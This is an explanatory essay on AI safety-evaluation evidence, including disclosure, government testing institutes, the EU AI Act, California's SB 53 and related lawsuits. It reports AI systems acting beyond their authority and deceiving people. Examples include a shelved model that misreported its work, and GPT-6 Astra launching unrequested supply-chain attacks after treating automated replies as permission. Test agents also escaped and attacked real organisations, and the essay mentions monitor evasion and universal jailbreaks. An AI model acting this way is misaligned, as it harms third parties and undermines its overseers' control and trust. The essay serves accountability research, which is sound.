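AI evaluations differ from drug trials in other ways too. A drug stays the same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy, while a developer may test several checkpoints of a model and release a different one. Drug trials specify their main outcomes in advance and compare patients with a control group, which many AI evaluations don't do. Publishing a trial report on an influenza drug wouldn't help anyone do harm, but publishing a transcript from a test of a model's weapons knowledge might. Timing is probably the biggest problem. Cochrane's four-year wait for the reports did harm even though the drug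 stayed on the market. If a critic had to wait four years for an AI model's test results, hardly anyone would still be using the model when they arrived.

### Two decisions in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model and OpenAI shelved another within a week. Both companies explained their decisions with tests that are mostly unpublished.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's policy distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The reason given in the summary is that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept that model below CB-2.

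A critic would first want to know how many weaknesses there were in total. The comparison is fairly convincing if Opus 5.5 failed to improve on three out of four, but weaker if there were ten and it overcame the other seven.

The argument also relies on the earlier judgment about Mythos 5.1, which depended heavily on a few human experts. Only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic limited the model to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. A critic would ask whether it would have scored higher with more time and tokens.

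A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual rise past the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 points and the developer judges its first model safe at 70. If each new model scores three points higher than the last, the fourth successor scores 82. The developer could make every comparison accurately and still wrongly conclude that this model is safe. It can prevent this by measuring each model against the threshold.

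Anthropic's threshold has changed too. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, CB-2 originally concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" but now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. A model that helped a competent team a great deal but couldn't replace its best scientist might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Without the underlying results, outsiders can't tell whether the new wording made a difference for Opus 5.5.

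Outside testing did not settle any of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks to study how much the model could speed up AI research, not weapons development (METR, 2026). METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

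None of this suggests that Opus 5.5 has reached CB-2. Anthropic also released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, which reduce the harm if the finding is wrong but are not evidence for the finding.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

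Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would carry on without permission. Reasonable people with the same data could disagree about where to strike that balance.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not say which ones. The public doesn't have the data, and the number of declines means little without it. If OpenAI had run 20 evaluations on two equally safe models, chance would make the newer one look worse in about ten of them. Two large declines in important tests would be a good reason to withhold a model, but two small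 ones might be noise.

Dye's model can apply even to a company that volunteered bad news about its own product. OpenAI was justifying a decision to withhold the AI model, and the bad results supported that decision. A developer that publishes the results that favour its decision will reveal successes when it releases a model and failures when it holds one back. Outsiders therefore can't tell from OpenAI's openness about these failures whether it would be as open about similar failures in a model it wanted to release.

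A decision to withhold a model is at least as hard to check as a decision to release one. Anyone can now test Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, but the public cannot query GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Cautious decisions may still get less scrutiny because they seem safe. A mistaken release can harm people who never used the model, whereas mistakenly withholding one mostly deprives customers of a better product. But GPT-6.1 Astra's results also matter for later decisions, since they would show what standard OpenAI applied. To judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard in November, a critic would need both models' scores on the two evaluations that OpenAI did not name.

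## What happens when only a government body holds the evidence?

A government body earns nothing from a model's release, so it has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result. But if only that body holds the evidence, the public still depends on an organization it cannot check. Official testers in Britain and the United States also depend on the developers to supply the models.

### How the two institutes get their models

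AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Both have obtained unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest account of what such an agreement can provide, though it comes from the developer.

From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of its user-monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off particular protections so AISI could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing the product, how it enforced its rules or how it trained its filters. By the end, AISI thought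 the safeguards were substantially stronger.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two unknown security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. These tests have a much clearer record of changing products than most private tests, but they led to repairs and did not reverse a release decision.

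Some of the institutes' findings appear in the developer's system card. UK AISI also publishes its own reports and lists a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. That test did not depend on the developer's agreement. In December 2025 the British government published a report on two years of AISI's tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

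A government body often publishes its evaluation results after the model's release. AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The Prime Minister had seen them before a speech on AI the previous day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Officials may therefore know about a danger and plan their response while customers are using the model and outside experts have no results to examine.

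### What a reader can check about GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September 2026 and published a report on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them.

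OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra in its opening summary as better aligned than Sol and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. Much further down, the card also reports AISI's early findings that Astra overstepped its limits far more often than Sol on at least one kind of task. OpenAI and AISI may both be right, since they used different tests, but a reader who had only OpenAI's summary would not learn what AISI found.

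A critic needs the number of runs to judge how precise the 29.2% is. With 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 18% to 43%, and with 480 runs, from about 25% to 33%. The gap between Astra and Sol would be unlikely to be due to chance even with 48 runs of each, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage.

The system card also reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope. When AISI explicitly ruled the internet out, this fell to two of 500. A reader can conclude that clear instructions prevent most of the behaviour but not all of it. The gap between the 12% and the other figure, 29.2%, is harder to explain. AISI may have used different tasks, settings or definitions of a complete attack, and a critic would need the scoring rules and transcripts to find out which.

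The transcripts would also help with a dispute about what counts as "unrequested". Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. OpenAI could argue that some of Astra's attacks were misunderstandings, and a critic could answer that a model should stop when its reasoning shows that no human has replied. Someone with the transcripts could count the attacks that followed such a reply and publish the attack rate with and without them, as METR did with cheating.

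According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have known it was in a simulation, which could make the attacks much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It also pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A model that believes its target is simulated may therefore still attack a real one.

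AISI also had little time and could not finish its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring during long tasks. It made no claim about how well OpenAI could monitor the model overall. It found no unprompted sabotage in a simulated AI company where Astra helped with safety research. Critics can use the limits AISI reported to identify the parts of a safety argument that its work cannot support.

### The final version of GPT-5.5

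OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting access to a similarly capable model, Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and completed a simulated intrusion into a company's network in two of ten attempts. Whether a public release was safe therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

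AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test that configuration. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He wrote that testing by AISI and CAISI was of limited use if they could not verify the final version and the company had no obligation to listen to them.

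Hashim's criticism is fair, although he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repair may have worked, and OpenAI also monitored users and could ban them. However, six hours roughly fits the trend DSIT reported in December, when the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. A capable attacker could also spend six hours. AISI's separately published capability scores do not resolve his criticism, because they measure what the model can do, not whether the repaired safeguards would stop someone from using those capabilities.

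### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has legal powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can investigate a developer in these steps:

1. It can open a structured dialogue with the developer before making any formal demand.
2. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose, the legal basis, the deadline and the possible fines.
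3. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning serious harm on a scale that affects the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
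5. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Refusing information or access is itself an offence, as is giving misleading answers.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the investigation. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act gives outside critics no right to see the evidence.

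The Code of Practice adds routine reporting. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. They may have up to 15 more business days if they act in good faith and send an interim report. In the full report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable, describes the tests and safeguards, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

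The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary describes the results at a high level and need not include the random samples.

The code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. After release, signatories give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms come closer than anything in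 the British or American arrangements to what outsiders would need to make a rival technical case, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. The obligations for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. Such a request does not mean that a developer has broken the law. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so officials may still be reading the Model Report when customers start using the model.

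### Testing the case for official custody

The best argument for official custody is that a government body can be given legal power to compel access. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, so it could not have compelled access if OpenAI and Anthropic had withheld their new models in September 2026, as reports suggested they might. The Commission could order access and fine a developer that refused. Even with those powers, it would still need staff who can use the access well.

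Government bodies can also draw on security expertise that few outsiders have. For its December tests, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped to review the design. The NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Private companies can have such expertise too, and SpecterOps, an American one, helped to build the network.

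The ChatGPT Agent case supports the argument about hazardous detail, because CAISI had good reason to tell OpenAI about the flaws before making them public. OpenAI fixed them quickly, though, so the need for secrecy was brief.

Zero Energy illustrates the danger of relying on one body's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. However, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI had made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a success rate of at least 78%, but only on the network with the error, and more runs would not have corrected it. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed from the same starting position, the comparison between the models still holds.

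AISI disclosed this error itself and plans to fix it. In the summer it had also disclosed a worse one, in which agents attacked real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs of a July cyber exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the people affected.

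AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it. Simon Willison, a software developer, read AISI's technical report and criticised the lack of network isolation. He found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that the safety filters were off too. He could make that argument because AISI had published the settings. AISI later announced security changes and ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, though there is no evidence that Willison's criticism prompted either step.

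There is less evidence that politics has affected test results. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI but changed its mind while he was starting the job. This suggests that CAISI's leadership can change quickly for reasons the public doesn't know, but it does not show that anyone altered a finding. A government hoping to attract AI companies, or to justify new rules for them, could influence which tests its institute runs and when it publishes the results. Outsiders would struggle to detect this from published reports alone.

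AISI's judgements can also go beyond the evidence it publishes. After the Zero Energy tests, AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This is plausible, but a critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated cannot check the claim without seeing the model behaviour it is based on.

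### The glyphosate studies

There has already been a long dispute in European food safety law over evidence that an official body held. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished studies from companies that sold glyphosate, which the cancer agency had not reviewed in full.

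Anthony Tweedie asked EFSA for two toxicity studies that it had used to set a safe daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament asked for the methods and results of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

The EU's General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019, in *Tweedie v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, even when disclosure would harm commercial interests. The court rejected EFSA's argument that the studies did not concern emissions, because farmers release glyphosate into the environment by using it as intended. It held that the public was entitled to know about the effects of those emissions as well as their quantity. The court did not decide whether glyphosate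 causes cancer.

A critic of an AI model could not easily use the same argument, since releasing software does not normally emit anything into the environment. The comparison still shows what outsiders can do with an official body's evidence once they get it.

EU food law changed soon afterwards. Since March 2021, Regulation 2019/1381 has required EFSA to publish the studies supporting an application early in its assessment, except for information that the applicant can justify keeping confidential. Other people can then comment and point to missing evidence. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of relevant studies when they commission them, so officials know if a study is never submitted. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to hide an unfavourable test. The judgments did not cause this reform, which the Commission had proposed in April 2018 after more than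 a million people signed a petition about glyphosate and pesticide approvals.

Outside reanalysis produced serious objections but did not stop the EU from renewing its approval of glyphosate. In 2017 Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised lawyers suing a glyphosate maker, reported eight significant increases in tumours that he said the European agencies had missed. The agencies stood by their conclusion, and the EU renewed the approval for five years that December. In 2021 Siegfried Knasmüller and Armen Nersesyan examined 53 company studies of genetic damage and judged only two fully reliable. The EU renewed the approval in 2023 for another ten years.

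This does not show that the reanalysis was wrong or that access was useless. The agencies considered a larger body of evidence, and experts disagree about how to interpret multiple tumour tests in animals. Access let the two sides argue about particular studies, but EFSA and the Commission did not have to accept the critics' reading. Access also came late, as Tweedie received EFSA's refusal in October 2014 and won in March 2019, more than a year after the 2017 renewal.

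### Three ways to hold the evidence

When only a government body holds the evidence, fewer people can leak dangerous details and a developer deals with only one institution. But if that body chooses a poor test or overlooks a missing result, nobody else can catch the mistake.

A second official body that holds the evidence can catch such mistakes. *Non-disclosure of Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies Obstructs the Safety Assessment of Pesticides in the European Union* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) compared what companies had submitted to American and European regulators. Companies had given the American regulator 35 studies on how pesticides affect the developing brain, but had not disclosed nine of them to the European authorities. The gap was visible only because there were two sets of files and outsiders could compare them.

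A second holder of the evidence adds more if it works independently of the first. Suppose an official tester and a second tester each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. Both will miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they use the same tasks and make the same mistakes. A joint assessment, like AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, pools the two bodies' skills but gives the public one result instead of two that could disagree.

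In the third arrangement, an official body holds the evidence and qualified critics have a right to examine it. The AI Act provides something similar but more limited, a scientific panel of independent experts that can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk and ask the Commission to request information. But the Commission selects the panel, and its members work for the regulator. A right of access would let critics outside that process see the evidence and publish a different conclusion.

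| Arrangement | What a critic can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One official holder | Check the published summary for gaps | Nobody outside can find an error that the summary hides |
| Several official holders | Compare their conclusions and look for missing tests | They may share methods, suppliers or political pressures |
| Official holder with access for qualified critics | Rescore results, question the method and publish a rival conclusion | Vetting takes time, and whoever decides who is qualified can exclude awkward critics |

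Only the third arrangement gives an outsider enough evidence to build a rival technical case. For GPT-6 Astra, a vetted critic could read AISI's transcripts in a secure room, count the attacks that followed an automatic reply and publish a corrected rate without describing any attack. To find out whether Astra behaves the same way when it believes its targets are real, the critic would also need the right to new runs on the same model.

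Critics' access to the evidence would also need a deadline. AISI published its Astra report 25 days after the launch, so a critic who received the transcripts that day could influence only whether OpenAI kept the model in use or how it restricted that use. To contest the release, critics would need access while the official tests were still under way. That means vetting them before anyone knows which model they will examine.

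## Which legal routes can force evidence out or a decision to be reconsidered?

An American court can order a developer to hand over a model's safety test results only after someone entitled to sue has brought a claim. Under California's AI safety law, only the attorney general can seek penalties. Critics can complain, testify and publish, but officials decide whether to act, and much of what officials obtain stays confidential. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, including the power to have a model withdrawn, but critics cannot use them either.

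### What California's SB 53 brings out

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

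A critic gets conclusions this way, but not test items, transcripts or scoring rules. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a court could order a company to produce it long after the release.

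California's SB 53 counts only a release to third parties as deployment. Companies send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only four kinds of event qualify:

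- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

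"Catastrophic" means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the fourth category applied.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. The fourth category looks the most relevant, since the agents had escaped their testing environment. But it requires both deception aimed at the developer's controls and a materially higher catastrophic risk, which leaves plenty of room to argue that an incident doesn't count.

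Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From 2027 it will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, so readers will not learn which model was involved in an incident.

Breaking SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The law gives nobody the power to block a release.

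### Audits and the other state laws

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so it produces no audit report for the public to read. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that outside reviewers could investigate the recent hacks only because OpenAI gave them access.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that may produce more audits. SB 813 directs a state agency to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. These organisations will assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Another article on the California State Senate website describes the system as voluntary. A developer that expects a bad review can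 therefore avoid one, though refusing would look more suspicious if most of its competitors had accepted.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These work better for checking a company's habits, such as whether it followed its own release rules, than for assessing a particular model. If a developer released a model one month after an audit, customers could use it for 11 months before the next one. Critics would also need the auditor's methods and findings, because they would learn very little from a certificate that the company had passed.

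New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, citizens cannot sue developers under the law.

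The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so critics cannot use it. Its final wording could affect even people who prefer the state laws, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. This was an early attempt to use the law against a release. The group based its claim on OpenAI's published documents and needed no private test data.

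OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for special protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model could also act independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

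Even on OpenAI's reading, critics had grounds to question the decision. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Anyone trying to settle the question would need the substitute tests and their results.

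SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the company's framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect OpenAI against a charge of making a misleading statement, but not against a charge of breaking its framework. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating, and the Midas Project could not sue under SB 53.

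The complaint also shows that such challenges depend heavily on what the developer chooses to promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to work with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says OpenAI "may" seek their input. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes and justifies them within 30 days. Critics can hold OpenAI only to the current version of its legal framework, so weaker commitments give them fewer grounds for a complaint.

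### What California's lawsuit could uncover

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The cover page of its complaint cites two older laws instead of SB 53. One prohibits unfair business practices, including misleading statements, and the other covers public nuisances, which harm a community or a considerable number of people. The state says OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions.

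The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has already made public that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and without a description of each one, the public can't tell how much danger resulted.

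The state had tried to get those descriptions. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI although every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

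If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The state could obtain the full list of incidents, transcripts, monitoring logs, internal safety rules and messages about whether to continue testing. Discovery could also show what OpenAI's staff knew when the company described its safeguards to the public, which no outside test can reveal.

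Evidence about whether a particular model was safe to release is harder to get. The state would have to show that this evidence was relevant to claims about testing and misleading statements. OpenAI could also ask the judge to limit access to trade secrets or dangerous details. The attorney general's experts might then read the transcripts while outside critics saw only what the parties filed publicly or presented at trial.

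The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, hardly enough to influence a release. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person who relied on a misleading statement. An order to improve testing might delay future models, but the suit came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

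Other states' lawsuits could also uncover internal evidence. Florida claimed in June 2026 that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). That case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it would reach different records from California's.

### A committee that can halt a release

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have separate authority over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets and can investigate how an organisation uses them, according to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions.

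The most useful requirement for safety is that OpenAI's directors consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the company had not resisted. But the public has few details about when or why the committee intervened, so critics cannot tell what evidence persuaded it or whether it would be equally strict with another model.

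Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI properly. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help with oversight. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The group also does not know whether anyone told the committee, before the Hugging Face attack, about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. These are good questions, but they do not prove that oversight failed, because most of the relevant records are private.

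OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon and asked that it cover when the committee had delayed models, what information the committee received and what resources it had. The attorneys general could press for those answers, but outsiders can only request them. According to the Economic Security Project, one coalition has urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI before the company sells shares to the public.

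### What official inquiries have made public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from companies. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The official did not disclose what evidence the companies had provided. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case or publishes a report. It would need a legal basis, such as deception, to challenge a company's conduct.

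The US Senate can be more open about what it learns, because senators can publish a company's answers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. A committee can also issue subpoenas, but a senator cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. Critics can use this testimony to ask specific questions, but it does not show how any one company tested a particular model.

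Australia's parliament has also held a hearing. The country has a direct interest because California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. Australian parliamentary committees usually publish transcripts of their public hearings, so critics can quote what a company's representatives say and compare it with later statements. Hearings are better suited to getting explanations than raw data, because a committee can ask why a monitor failed but has little time to examine thousands of model transcripts.

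Inquiries can also discourage the people they depend on from speaking up. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about testing any of its models, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those people would be valuable witnesses, but any who raised a concern in confidence might not want a state government to have their name, and their colleagues might keep quiet about later concerns.

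### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects some employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The employee can ask for a temporary court order, and the judge must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage others from speaking up. An employee who wins may recover legal costs. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

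These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list journalists or external evaluators.

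SB 53 does not specifically protect an employee who gives METR a transcript showing that a monitor failed, even though the disclosure may help the public. This gap matters for the two former OpenAI employees who believe the company dismissed them over their communications with evaluators. An employee would have stronger protection for sending the same transcript to the attorney general, but that report would be exempt from public records requests, so outside critics might never learn of it.

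There is a reasonable case for that rule, since an employee may misjudge which details are dangerous and an attorney general can investigate before anyone publishes them. But the rule relies on the attorney general to act, and the law sets no deadline.

### Protection for outside researchers

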